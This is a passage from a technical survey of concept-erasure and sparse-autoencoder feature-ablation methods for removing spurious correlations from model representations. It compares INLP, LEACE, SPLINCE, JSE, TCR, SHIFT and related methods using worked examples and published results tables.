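The concept is also still present, since m − 0.8s contains s. The covariance with s is zero only because the contributions of m and s cancel in the training proportions. In new data where m and s are independent, a threshold at zero would identify s in 69% of cases.

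INLP instead fails in its second round. With a least-squares probe, the first round deletes the direction (0.20, 0.61), leaving the score 0.61z₁ − 0.20z₂. This does little harm, with 90% accuracy in the majority groups and 99% in the minority groups. But the score is still correlated with the concept, so INLP runs a second round and deletes the only direction left.

### Why probes use task features

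In the worked example, a probe for s gains accuracy by using m because the concept's own coordinate is noisy. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a probe can use task features even when those features don't improve its accuracy.

Their lemma assumes that the representation splits cleanly into task features z_m and concept features z_s, and that the concept features alone predict the concept perfectly. The *clean* probe is the max-margin classifier that uses only z_s, and its *margin points* are the training examples closest to its boundary. If some linear function of the task features predicts the concept correctly on the margin points, the max-margin probe on the whole representation has the form

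$$c(z)=w_s\cdot z_s+w_m\cdot z_m,\qquad w_m\neq 0$$

This is because tilting the clean probe slightly towards the task features moves every margin point further from the boundary. The other examples were already further away, so a small enough tilt keeps them outside the margin. The tilted probe therefore has a larger margin, and training selects it over the clean one. The correlation only has to hold for the margin points, which may be a small part of the data. With a single concept feature, this condition is also necessary.

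Four examples show the effect. Let their task and concept features (z_m, z_s) be (1, 1), (−1, −1), (−1, 3) and (1, −3), where the sign of each feature gives the corresponding label. The concept feature alone separates the concept values perfectly, with a margin of 1. The first two examples lie on this margin, and their task feature agrees with the concept. A concept probe that weights both features equally has a margin of √2, the largest possible. Deleting the probe's direction leaves only the difference z_m − z_s, which is 0 for both (1, 1) and (−1, −1), so these two examples become identical even though their task labels differ.

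Kumar and colleagues then proved what this does to INLP:

- **In the first round**, the projection mixes task and concept features. If the probe happened to use only task features, the projection damages those and leaves the concept untouched. Later projections cannot undo the damage.
- **In later rounds**, each projection shortens the representation vectors unless its direction adds nothing to those already deleted. With enough rounds, every representation can shrink to zero.

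They conjecture that other probe-based erasers fail similarly, and found related problems in adversarial training. The worked example shows that avoiding probes isn't enough, because a covariance computed on correlated data also includes task information.

### Tests on classifiers that never used the concept

It is usually hard to tell whether an eraser removed the right features, because nobody knows which features the classifier used. Kumar and colleagues avoided this problem by training classifiers on examples that all had the same concept value. The concept could not help predict the task label in training, so removing it should leave the classifiers' predictions unchanged. The researchers then applied INLP, using data in which the concept varied and was correlated with the task to different degrees.

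| Data | Main task | Concept | Accuracy after INLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic text | Does the sentence contain a number word? | Sentence length | 50% at every correlation, including none |
| MultiNLI | Does the second sentence contradict the first? | Negation words | Chance whenever there was a correlation |
| Twitter-PAN16 | Did the tweet mention another user? | Author's gender | Below 60% whenever there was a correlation |
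| Twitter-AAE | Is the tweet positive or negative? | Author's race | Below 60% whenever there was a correlation |

The synthetic text was an especially favourable test because the task features could perfectly predict the task label, and the concept features the concept label. Accuracy still fell to chance, and fell faster when the correlation was stronger.

Kumar and colleagues kept the head frozen in these tests. A refitted head might recover task features that the projections had moved rather than deleted, so the figures probably overstate the loss of information in the early rounds. Refitting can't recover task features once the projections have deleted them.

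Stopping INLP when task accuracy starts to drop, a common rule, doesn't solve the problem. On the synthetic text with 80% agreement between concept and task, the original classifier ignored the concept, sentence length. INLP made the classifier depend on it: when INLP stopped under this rule, changing the sentence length changed the predicted probability by about 25%.

The results also undermine *amnesic probing*, in which researchers erase a concept from a model and treat a drop in task accuracy as evidence that the model was using it. Accuracy dropped here for classifiers that had never used the concept.

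### Fitting the eraser on balanced groups

The direction (0.8, 1) in the worked example depends on how common each group is. If an engineer gives the four groups equal weight when computing the covariances, m and s become uncorrelated. The covariance with the concept is then (0, 1), so the eraser deletes only the second coordinate. The head's accuracy is Φ(1/0.5) = 97.7% in every group, even if the engineer fits the head on the original, unbalanced data.

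Fitting the eraser within a single task class has the same effect, because m does not vary within a class. This is one reason to train each INLP probe on examples from one class, as in the original INLP classification experiments.

Even when the balanced eraser works, the concept can remain predictable on the original training data. A threshold on z₁ still predicts it with 88% accuracy, although z₁ contains only m and noise. This is because someone who recognises the bird can guess the background from the correlation. Requiring a linear eraser to hide the concept on correlated data therefore forces it to damage the task features.

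Balancing requires examples labeled for both the concept and the task, including enough from the rare groups. In Waterbirds, one way to estimate the concept direction is to take the difference between the two backgrounds for each kind of bird and average the two differences. Sampling error adds a random vector to this estimate. If the noise has the same standard deviation in every dimension, the vector's length is about 0.9 standard deviations in 128 dimensions and 3.5 in 2,048. Nearly three-quarters of the squared error comes from the 56 waterbirds on land. Reducing the dimension first therefore matters more here than with an ordinary eraser.

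An engineer with balanced data can also refit the head on it without erasing anything. In the worked example, this gives the same 97.7% in every group.

### Joint subspace estimation

Holstege and colleagues keep the original group proportions and estimate the task directions together with the concept directions. Their method, joint subspace estimation (JSE), assumes that the two subspaces are orthogonal, so every concept direction is perpendicular to every task direction. It fits one logistic regression for each label under this constraint:

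$$\min\;\sum_i \ell\big(a_i,\;w_a\cdot z_i+b_a\big)+\ell\big(y_i,\;w_y\cdot z_i+b_y\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w_a\cdot w_y=0$$

In the worked example, separate least-squares classifiers have the weights (0.61, 0.20) for the task and (0.20, 0.61) for the concept, so each tilts 18 degrees towards the other's coordinate. The joint fit must keep the two weight vectors perpendicular, so it cannot tilt both inwards. Since m and s are equally noisy, the two tilts cancel and the fit returns the coordinates themselves. If one coordinate were noisier, the tilts would generally not cancel completely.

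#### The nested loops

A concept or task may occupy several directions, so one joint fit can still leave task information in the concept direction. JSE therefore uses two loops:

1. Fit the two classifiers jointly and scale their weight vectors to length 1.
2. If the task direction passes the tests below, delete it from a working copy of the representations and repeat step 1 on that copy.
3. When no further task direction passes, take the current concept direction. It is perpendicular to all the task directions found so far.
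4. If this concept direction passes its own tests, add it to the concept subspace, delete that subspace from the original representations and return to step 1. Otherwise, stop.

The engineer then deletes the concept subspace and fits a new head. Swapping the inner and outer loops made little difference in the experiments.

A concept direction has to pass two t-tests. A logistic regression that uses only the representation's component along that direction must predict the concept better than a constant guess does, and better than a similar regression predicts the task label. The tests for a task direction are the same with the roles reversed. Both tests compare weighted averages of the classifiers' losses over the four groups.

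INLP uses only the first of JSE's tests. On 20-dimensional synthetic data with a correlation of 0.8 between the task and concept features, INLP deleted a direction that predicted the task better than it predicted the concept. JSE's second test would reject that direction.

#### Comparison with other erasers

Holstege and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 image network on versions of Waterbirds where the background matched the bird in 50% to 90% of the training images. They then tested each eraser on images without the correlation. The table gives the worst-group accuracies, with the worked example for comparison.

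| Agreement in training | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example, erased on training data | 97.7% | 94.2% | 86.7% | 75.4% | 62.3% |
| Waterbirds, ordinary training | 87.3% | 85.2% | 83.6% | 81.7% | 72.4% |
| Waterbirds, INLP | 87.4% | 88.5% | 85.2% | 81.0% | 71.8% |
| Waterbirds, LEACE | 87.6% | 86.2% | 81.0% | 73.7% | 61.1% |
| Waterbirds, RLACE | 87.5% | 86.0% | 80.4% | 73.1% | 57.4% |
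| Waterbirds, JSE | 87.6% | 88.6% | 88.0% | 88.8% | 87.8% |

LEACE and RLACE do the most harm where the spurious correlation is strongest, which is where a remedy is most needed. LEACE closely matches the worked example at high agreement partly by chance, because the example's noise level is arbitrary. But its errors are also distributed across the groups as the example predicts. At 90% agreement, LEACE had 61% and 79% accuracy in the two majority groups, compared with 91% and 95% in the minority groups. Ordinary training had the opposite pattern, with 98% and 92% in the majority groups and 77% and 73% in the minority groups. JSE's accuracy was between 88% and 92% in all four groups.

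JSE's advantage was smaller on CelebA and MultiNLI. On CelebA, its worst-group accuracy fell from 80.9% without a correlation to 74.4% at 90% agreement. Holstege and colleagues suspect that a stronger correlation makes the method more sensitive to noise in limited data. On MultiNLI, where the concept was "!!" at the end of some sentences, JSE did about as well as LEACE and RLACE. Fine-tuning may have made the concept and task features overlap in BERT, so no pair of perpendicular subspaces could separate them.

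A second MultiNLI test fits this explanation. Holstege and colleagues trained BERT only on examples without "!!", as in Kumar and colleagues' test, and then erased the punctuation. JSE was the only erasure method that did not lower worst-group accuracy. A network trained without the correlation would be less likely to merge the two kinds of feature.

The orthogonality assumption is JSE's main theoretical weakness. Holstege and colleagues respond that the true subspaces need not be orthogonal if the representation has many dimensions, because JSE can still find orthogonal parts of them that predict each label well. But this does not guarantee that the parts JSE leaves behind are harmless. JSE also does not provide linear guardedness, as Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters later pointed out. In the worked example, JSE keeps m, so a probe on the training data would still predict the concept well.

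### SPLINCE

Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters introduced SPLINCE, called SPLICE in early versions of their paper, to keep linear guardedness while protecting the task. Among all the linear erasers P that satisfy two constraints, it chooses the one that changes the representations least:

$$P\,\Sigma_{za}=0,\qquad P\,\Sigma_{zy}=\Sigma_{zy}$$

The first constraint, on the kernel of P, is the same as for LEACE. The second, on the range of P, requires the covariance between the representation and the task label to stay unchanged.

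For a two-valued concept and a two-valued task, the solution takes only a few steps. Let W be the whitening matrix from LEACE, and let u = WΣ_za and t = WΣ_zy be the whitened concept and task directions. Subtracting from u its component along t gives

$$v=u-\frac{u\cdot t}{t\cdot t}\,t$$

and the eraser is

$$z'=z-\Sigma_{za}\,\frac{v^{\top}W(z-\mu)}{v\cdot u}$$

Replacing v with u gives LEACE. Both methods subtract a multiple of Σ_za from each representation, but SPLINCE computes the multiple from a score that is uncorrelated with the task label. If the concept and task directions coincide, v is zero and no solution exists.

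#### Why the same kernel gives the same predictions

In the worked example, every eraser with the kernel (0.8, 1) outputs a multiple of the same score, q = z₁ − 0.8z₂:

| Eraser | Output | Covariance of the output with m |
|---|---|---|
| SAL or mean projection | (0.61q, −0.49q) | (0.22, −0.18) |
| LEACE | (0.79q, −0.26q) | (0.29, −0.09) |
| SPLINCE | (2.78q, 2.22q) | (1, 0.8) |

SPLINCE stretches q to restore the original covariance with the task, (1, 0.8), but this also stretches the noise. A refitted head still gets only 62% of the majority cases right.

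Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters generalise this result with a theorem about projections that have the same kernel. Such projections discard the same information, so an invertible linear map converts one's output into the other's. Any head for the first output therefore has a counterpart for the second that gives every example the same score. Without regularisation, the training loss depends only on those scores, so SPLINCE can't improve on LEACE once the head is refitted, however much task covariance it preserves.

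The range matters when nobody refits the head. In the worked example, a fixed head that uses only the first coordinate would receive 0.79q from LEACE and 2.78q from SPLINCE. The covariance of its score with m would fall from 1 to 0.29 under LEACE but stay at 1 under SPLINCE.

#### Stereotypical and factual gender

SPLINCE suits language models because engineers usually want to edit them without retraining the output layer. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters tested it on Llama models, aiming to remove stereotypical gender and preserve factual gender. A stereotype links "plumber" to men, while "waitress" refers to a woman by definition. Stereotypical and factual gender are correlated, so an ordinary eraser for the stereotype also removes some of the factual information. SPLINCE reduced the models' reliance on the stereotype and preserved factual gender better than LEACE did.

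This is the kind of partial removal that "nurse" and "mother" require. It also fits the theory, because the projection's range affects a model whose output layer stays fixed. It is not evidence that SPLINCE would raise the worst-group accuracy of a classifier with a refitted head.

### Disentangling before erasing

A third approach changes the representation first, so that erasing the concept later removes less task information. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (October 2026) introduces one such method, Topological Concept Representations (TCR). It scores how well a linear probe can recover each label, then measures how much erasing one label lowers the other's score.

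The score R is the loss of the best constant guess minus the loss of the fitted probe. The interference of the concept a with the task y is

$$r_{a\to y}=1-\frac{R_y(\text{after erasing }a)}{R_y(\text{before})}$$

with LEACE as the eraser. If erasing the background lowers the bird's score from 0.5 to 0.1, the interference is 0.8. TCR averages the interference in both directions and multiplies the result by the smaller of the two scores.

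The method treats the scores as the heights of two peaks, and this product as the height of the saddle between them. It then trains a transformation of the representation to lower the saddle. For larger sets of concepts, a *persistence diagram* records the heights at which peaks appear and merge. With one concept and one task, there are only two peaks and a saddle, so the topology adds little to their three heights.

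In the experiments, the transformation was a small nonlinear network with one hidden layer, trained for 200 steps on frozen representations reduced to 128 dimensions. An ordinary eraser was then applied to the transformed representations. A second version, TCR-ERA, skips the eraser and trains the transformation to lower the concept's score directly while preserving the task's score.

#### Results on four datasets

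The image network was a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet, and the text network was BERT without fine-tuning. The datasets were Waterbirds, DIAL-Mention, Jigsaw, and the surgeon and nurse biographies from Bias in Bios. In DIAL-Mention, the task is to tell whether a tweet originally mentioned another user, and the concept is the tweet's dialect. In Jigsaw, the task is to detect toxic comments, and the concept is whether the comment mentions gender or sexual orientation.

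The table gives worst-group accuracies. Every method except the untouched representation had to keep linear leakage below 10%, where 0% is chance and 100% is perfect prediction.

| Method | Waterbirds | Surgeons and nurses | DIAL-Mention | Jigsaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 56.5% | 78.8% | 39.2% | 53.3% |
| INLP | 27.9% | 59.5% | 52.1% | 55.6% |
| RLACE | 14.6% | 59.5% | 50.8% | 53.3% |
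| LEACE | 13.7% | 59.5% | 50.5% | 52.6% |
| SPLINCE | 13.7% | 59.0% | 50.5% | 52.6% |
| Disentangling, then LEACE | 74.5% | 81.6% | 58.0% | 60.6% |
| Disentangling, then SPLINCE | 74.2% | 81.5% | 58.0% | 60.6% |
| TCR-ERA | 71.2% | 86.5% | 55.7% | 57.4% |

LEACE's 13.7% accuracy on one Waterbirds group is easy to overlook because its average accuracy was 85.7%. That group must be one of the two waterbird groups, each of which makes up 11% of the test images. Each landbird group makes up 39%, so 13.7% accuracy on one of those would have pulled the average below 67%. The worked example suggests the group is waterbirds on water, the larger waterbird group in training. Landbirds also make up 77% of the training images, so the refitted head probably classifies doubtful cases as landbirds.

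LEACE makes the smallest edit that achieves guardedness, but a small edit can still be harmful. After LEACE, the Waterbirds representations were about 85% similar to the originals on centred kernel alignment, a measure where 100% means the same geometry up to rotation and scale.

LEACE and SPLINCE have the same worst-group accuracy to two decimal places on three of the four datasets. The theorem implies such a match because the two methods have the same kernel and the experiment refits the head. However, the refit penalized large weights, so the theorem applies only approximately, which could explain the half-point difference on the biographies.

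#### How disentangling can satisfy a linear test

After disentangling, LEACE meets the same leakage limit without destroying the task information. In the worked example, ignoring noise, a nonlinear transformation could place majority examples at m and minority examples at 9m, which a linear eraser cannot do. The average for s = +1 would be 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−9) = 0, and the average for s = −1 would also be 0. The concept is then linearly guarded, but the sign of the representation gives the task label perfectly and predicts the concept correctly in 90% of cases.

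TCR may be doing something similar, since stronger probes can still easily find the concept. On Waterbirds, leakage to a nonlinear probe was 79.8% for the untouched representation, 74.6% after LEACE, and 78.6% after disentangling and LEACE. The improvement is therefore in task accuracy at equal linear leakage, which doesn't help someone who needs to keep the concept secret.

Nonlinearity alone doesn't explain TCR's gains, since two nonlinear erasers, KRaM and Obliviator, reached only 9.1% and 18.7% on Waterbirds. TCR's advantage depends on the strict leakage limit. On the biographies, INLP reached 84.5% worst-group accuracy when allowed about 46% leakage, close to TCR's 85.5%. The advantage also depends on the correlation between concept and task. When dialect and task were independent in the DIAL-Mention training data, TCR and the best other eraser tied at 68.2%, but TCR led by 3 to 4 points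 when the two agreed in 60% to 90% of examples.

The method needs concept labels for both training and validation data, because settings in the experiments were chosen partly by worst-group accuracy on the validation set. Disentangling followed by LEACE took a modest 47 seconds on Waterbirds, compared with 0.03 seconds for LEACE alone.

### When an ordinary eraser still helps

On DIAL-Mention, LEACE raised worst-group accuracy from 39.2% to 50.5%, even though dialect and task agreed in 90% of the training examples. In the worked example, the same level of agreement made erasure harmful. The results may differ because the task is much harder to predict from these tweets. Without erasure, average accuracy was 65% on DIAL-Mention, compared with 89% on Waterbirds and 97% on the biographies.

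The worked example behaves in the same way if the task coordinate's noise rises from 0.5 to 2 while the concept's noise stays at 0.5. The least-squares head then relies mostly on the concept, with task and concept weights in the ratio 0.61 to 3.2, and gets only 10% of the minority cases right. An eraser fitted on the training data still leaves m − 0.8s, but accuracy is then 54% in the majority groups and 81% in the minority groups. The eraser therefore raises worst-group accuracy from 10% to 54%, although it damages the task features just as before.

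Ordinary erasure therefore helps when the original classifier relies so heavily on the concept that this reliance does more harm than losing some task information. Fitting the eraser on balanced groups works better in this case too, giving 69% accuracy in every group.

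## Ablating individual learned features

Erasers fitted to concept labels fail when the concept and the task label coincide in every example. If all the professors in the data are men and all the nurses are women, the representation has the same covariance with gender as with profession. LEACE then deletes both, and SPLINCE has no solution.

Feature ablation first splits the representation into many learned features, without using labels. A person or an automatic score picks out the features that carry the spurious concept, and the engineer sets those to zero. The features usually come from a sparse autoencoder, the dictionary network that can also list candidate concepts:

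$$z=b+\sum_i f_i(z)\,v_i+\varepsilon(z),\qquad z'=z-\sum_{i\in S} f_i(z)\,v_i$$

Here f_i is the activation of feature i, v_i is its direction, b is a constant, and ε is the reconstruction error, the part of z that the dictionary misses. The second formula ablates the features in the set S. Most activations are zero on any given input, so ablating a feature for lakes changes only the representations of pictures with lakes, whereas a linear eraser changes the representation of nearly every input. But unlike LEACE, which guarantees equal group means on the fitting data, ablation provides no guarantee about what remains of the concept.

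### SHIFT: a person judges the features

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, tested this idea on the hardest case. From Bias in Bios they took a training set of only male professors and female nurses, and a balanced test set with equal numbers of all four groups. The classifier was a linear head on Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million parameters. Their method, SHIFT, works as follows:

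1. Train sparse autoencoders on the components of every layer.
2. Estimate how much the classifier's loss m would change if each feature were zero. An exact answer needs a separate run for each feature, so a gradient gives an approximation, −f_i × ∂m/∂f_i. With an activation of 2 and a gradient of −0.3, ablation should raise the loss by about 0.6. Marks and colleagues improved the estimate by using gradients at ten points between zero and the actual activation.
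3. Keep the features with large effects. There were 67.
4. Have a person look at the texts that activate each feature most and the words whose probabilities it changes most. They judged 55 features irrelevant to profession, including some that promote female-associated language in biographies of women.
5. Set those 55 features to zero.
6. Optionally, train the classifier further on the same biased data.

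The table gives accuracies on the balanced set. The gender column shows how often the prediction matches the person's gender, so 50% is ideal.

| Method | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with further training | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
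| 55 neurons chosen with gender labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| 55 features chosen with gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| Classifier trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Concept bottleneck probing classifies a text by how similar its representation is to a list of concept vectors. The methods in the rows with gender labels ablate whatever contributes most to predicting gender on the balanced set, so they use information that SHIFT does not have. Choosing what to ablate by human judgement still led to higher worst-group accuracy than choosing with those labels. A ranking by effect on gender prediction may also pick features that help identify the profession, which a person would keep.

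Further training helped even though gender still predicted profession perfectly in the training data, presumably because the ablated model contained little gender information to relearn. This 2024 result is now mainly of historical interest. It covers one pair of professions and a very small model, and the method required inspecting 67 features by hand.

### The Spurious Correlation Removal score

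Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, turned SHIFT into an automatic score called Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR). They train a classifier on a fully biased pair of classes, such as male professors and female nurses. A second probe, trained to predict gender, replaces the human judge. Features rank highly if their direction aligns with this probe and their average activation differs between the genders. The benchmark ablates the top k features and measures the biased classifier's accuracy A on balanced data:

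$$S=\frac{A_{\text{ablated}}-A_{\text{biased}}}{A_{\text{ideal}}-A_{\text{biased}}}$$

A_ideal is the accuracy of a probe trained directly on the intended label. A score of 1 means that ablation recovers all the accuracy lost to the spurious correlation. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) specifies that the biased classifier is not retrained after the ablation. Karvonen and colleagues use gender as the concept for four pairs of professions, and sentiment for four pairs of Amazon product categories.

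By this formula, SHIFT without further training would score (88.5 − 61.9)/(93.0 − 61.9) = 0.86. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) reports much lower automatic scores for a widely used dictionary on the language model Gemma 2 2B, 0.17 with ten features ablated and 0.35 with 500. These scores are only loosely comparable with SHIFT's because SHIFT used another model, relied on a person's judgement and ablated features throughout the network, whereas the benchmark edits one layer.

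SCR tests whether a dictionary keeps the spurious concept in a few features separate from the task. It uses average accuracy on balanced data, so the score can be high even when the ablation harms one group.

#### Results from 2026

In an autoencoder, each feature has an encoder direction, which detects it, and a decoder direction, which writes it back into the representation. In *Aligned Training*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) force the inner product of the two directions to equal 1 during training, which nearly eliminates features that never activate. With 65,000 features, this raised SCR at every sparsity level on the language model Pythia 160M. On Gemma 2 2B, standard training was slightly better when up to about 110 features were active at once, and aligned training was better above that. Brzozowski and Chung suggest that alignment helps more when the autoencoder has to be more selective,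 but on Gemma its advantage grew as the autoencoder became less selective, with more features active at once.

In *Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026) replaced 30% of the words in the autoencoder's training text with "..." to break up words that usually occur together. The table shows SCR in percent, first without masking and then with it.

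| Features active at once | Pythia 160M | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 19.8 → 20.3 | 22.8 → 21.2 |
| 40 | 25.8 → 25.0 | 23.0 → 30.1 |
| 80 | 20.1 → 27.6 | 31.3 → 30.7 |
| 160 | 8.4 → 20.2 | 28.5 → 32.8 |

Half of these differences are probably noise. Chanin scored the same dictionary five times with different random seeds and concluded that two single scores must differ by at least 3.1 points to be distinguishable when ten features are ablated, and by 8.6 points when 500 are. Four of the eight changes in the table exceed 3.1 points, and all four are improvements. But that threshold doesn't account for randomness in training the dictionary. When Chanin compared four similar designs with three training seeds each, a different design scored highest on SCR for each seed with five or ten ablated features.

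#### Doubts about the score itself

Chanin also tested whether better dictionaries get higher SCR scores. Judging a dictionary's quality requires knowing the true features, so the test used synthetic representations built from a known list of features. With ten features ablated, 11 of 35 trained dictionaries scored higher than a perfect one. The rank correlation between SCR and true quality was +0.65 with ten features ablated, but −0.64 with 500.

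One possible reason is that the benchmark always ablates a fixed number of features. A perfect dictionary needs only one feature for the spurious concept, so when ten are ablated, the other nine ablations may hurt performance on the task. On Gemma 2 2B, the score with ten ablated features also fell during training for two of four dictionaries. Chanin recommends against using SCR, so the 2026 gains are weak evidence that either training method makes spurious concepts easier to remove.

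### Choosing features by correlation

*Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) uses a simpler approach. It selects every feature whose average activation on training examples with the spurious concept exceeds its average on examples without the concept by a set threshold.

On confounded data, this rule has the same flaw as a linear eraser. Suppose a feature detects webbed feet, with activation 1 on every waterbird and 0 on every landbird. In the Waterbirds training set, its average activation is 1,057/1,241 = 0.85 on water backgrounds and 56/3,554 = 0.02 on land backgrounds. The rule would mark it as a background feature, although it detects only the bird. If all four bird-background groups have equal weight, the difference between the two averages is zero.

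In *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders*, Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues (2026) used equal numbers of images from each group. They trained an autoencoder on the representations of a fine-tuned image network, set the 1% of features most correlated with the spurious concept to zero, and passed the reconstruction to the network's unchanged head. Their second dataset, ISIC, contains photographs of skin tumours. Coloured bandages appear in half of the benign training images but only 0.5% of malignant ones.

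The table gives worst-group accuracy with 25 and then 200 labelled images per group. Deep feature reweighting, Kirichenko and colleagues' method, refits the head on balanced data.

| Network and data | Unedited | Feature ablation | Deep feature reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, Waterbirds | 67.9% | 83.3%, 83.6% | 78.4%, 83.4% |
| ResNet-50, ISIC | 33.5% | 74.9%, 74.8% | 20.6%, 73.0% |
| AlexNet, Waterbirds | 20.2% | 41.2%, 50.3% | 58.4%, 57.0% |
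| AlexNet, ISIC | 38.6% | 52.8%, 58.9% | 47.0%, 66.1% |

Ablation needs few labels because it only has to rank features, whereas refitting a head requires estimating thousands of weights. Ablation reached 81.8% on ResNet-50 with 25 labelled waterbirds on each background and no labelled landbirds. Restricting the labels to one class removes the correlation between task and concept, as it does when engineers fit a linear eraser. Ablation's results are much less impressive on AlexNet, an older and weaker network.

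Features can also correlate with a concept by chance. If none of 32,768 features were related to a concept, a test at the 5% level would still flag about 1,640 of them. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) addresses this by comparing each feature with a synthetic copy that has the same correlations with the other features but no link to the label. Of the 512 most active features in a Pythia-70M dictionary, 129 passed this test for sentiment, with a target of at most 10% false discoveries. A feature that merely duplicates another may also fail the test, so Enkhbayar's conclusion that the other 75% carry no relevant signal is too strong.

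### Select-and-Project: zeroing compared with projection

Bărbălau, Păduraru and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sparse Autoencoders*, compared zeroing features with a linear projection on the same data. Their method, Select-and-Project, uses only the encoder half of the autoencoder. It selects the features whose encoder scores differ most between men and women, then trains a logistic regression to predict gender from those scores. With e_i for the encoder direction of feature i and w_i for its weight in the regression, it deletes a single direction:

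$$v=\sum_{i\in S} w_i\,e_i$$

The encoder scores are linear in z before thresholding, so v is the weight vector of a linear probe for gender, limited to combinations of the selected encoder directions. Select-and-Project is therefore equivalent to one round of INLP with this restricted probe, and the dictionary contributes only the restriction.

Bărbălau and colleagues tested the methods on CLIP representations of CelebA using two measures. The first compares the gender mix of retrieved images with that of the dataset, and lower scores are better. The second is the worst-group AUC for hair colour, where 0.5 is chance.

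| Edit | Gender imbalance (KL divergence) | Worst-group AUC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.114 | 0.755 |
| Set the selected features to zero | 0.061 | 0.528 |
| Project out their decoder directions | 0.067 | 0.652 |
| Project out the encoder direction v | 0.035 | 0.629 |
| Same, with interpolated encoder weights | 0.079 | 0.752 |

With the same selected features, projecting out v reduced the imbalance more than zeroing did and lowered task accuracy less. Zeroing left accuracy on the worst group close to chance. Some of the lost accuracy may come from replacing the representation with the autoencoder's reconstruction, which discards the error term.

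Interpolating the encoder weights before the projection restored task performance but lost more than half of the reduction in imbalance. Bărbălau and colleagues report a 3.2-fold improvement over the conventional use of autoencoders, but that baseline selected its features with a linear probe and left more imbalance (0.260) than no edit. With the better feature selection, simply zeroing the features left an imbalance of 0.061, lower than the 0.079 of their final method. An earlier linear method that edits CLIP's text prompts without a dictionary reached 0.071.

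### Does each concept have its own features?

Ablation works best when a few features carry the spurious concept and nothing else. Larger dictionaries often break a concept into finer pieces, called *feature splitting*. Karvonen and colleagues found that SCR fell for most designs as dictionaries grew from 4,000 to 65,000 features, and they suspect splitting is the cause. The main exception was the Matryoshka design, which learns nested dictionaries from coarse to fine.

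In *feature absorption*, a general feature stops responding to inputs that a more specific feature already covers. Karvonen and colleagues describe a feature for words starting with S that responds to 95% of such words and misses an arbitrary 5%. A feature for water might fail on harbours because a harbour feature has absorbed them. Ablating the water feature would then leave the water background intact in the model's representation of every harbour scene, and a person looking at the images that activate the feature most strongly would not notice that harbours were missing.

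The reconstruction error can also carry the concept. In Marks and colleagues' dictionaries, this error accounted for 1% to 15% of the variance. SAEBench adds the error back after ablation, so any part of the concept in it survives. Discarding the error removes that part, but also removes any task information the error contains. Performance on a grammar task dropped severely when Marks and colleagues discarded the errors in the model's main information stream. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) used a general dictionary and a specialised one to map the Bias in Bios classifier, and its maps include error terms that affect the prediction.

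### Stability across training seeds

Two autoencoders trained on the same data from different random seeds learn different features. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, a study from November 2026, tested whether an ablation in one dictionary has an equivalent in another. Li trained five autoencoders in each of three settings on the image encoders DINOv2 and SigLIP, and matched their features one to one by direction. Let δ be the change in the encoder's output after ablating a feature, and δ′ the change after ablating its match. The error, summed over held-out images, is

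$$\epsilon=\frac{\sum\lVert\delta'-\delta\rVert^2}{\sum\lVert\delta\rVert^2}$$

An ablation carries over if ε is at most 0.25, so the difference can be at most half as large as the original change.

| Setting | Matched pairs that pass | Features that pass in all four other dictionaries |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6, 6,144 features | 304 of 2,560 (12%) | 50 of 640 (8%) |
| SigLIP, layer 11, 6,144 features | 1,057 of 2,560 (41%) | 211 of 640 (33%) |
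| DINOv2, layer 11, 3,072 features | 1,790 of 2,560 (70%) | 368 of 640 (57%) |

None of the 4,608 pairs passed when Li shuffled the matches, so the passes are not due to chance. But in DINOv2's layer 6, 208 of 512 pairs failed even though their encoder and decoder directions both had cosine similarities above 0.7.

Two features can have the same decoder direction and still respond to different parts of an image. At the edited layer, the error equals 1 + r² − 2rcρ, where c is the cosine similarity between their decoder directions, ρ measures how well their activations agree across image patches, and r is the ratio of their sizes. With c = 0.95, ρ = 0.9 and r = 1, the error is 0.29, so the pair fails at that layer. Calculating this error takes much less compute than running the rest of the encoder, and it predicted all but 23 to 34 of the 2,560 outcomes in each setting.

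Splitting does not explain most of the failures. When Li replaced the single match with a fitted combination of all the features in the other dictionary, the number of passes rose only from 304 to 345, from 1,057 to 1,104 and from 1,790 to 1,852.

An engineer who retrains a dictionary therefore has to judge its features again. The overall effect on a classifier may be more stable than the individual features, because different sets of features can cover the same concept. Ahsan and colleagues retrained their autoencoder with three seeds. When they had labels for all four groups, the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds with ResNet-50 was at most 1.1 points.

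### Ablating neurons directly

Some methods skip the dictionary and edit the network's own neurons. In He, Xu and Yao (2025), in *Erasing Spurious Correlations with Activations*, the method EvA treats each coordinate of the representation as a feature and decides separately for each class whether the head may use it:

1. If unbiased data is available, compare the coordinate's activations for that class in the training data and the unbiased data. A large difference marks the coordinate as spurious.
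2. Otherwise, estimate how much the coordinate contributes to the classifier's confidence, as the predicted probability of the class times the head's weight times the activation. The largest contributions count as spurious.
3. Set the head's weights on the marked coordinates to zero for that class, and refit the remaining weights.

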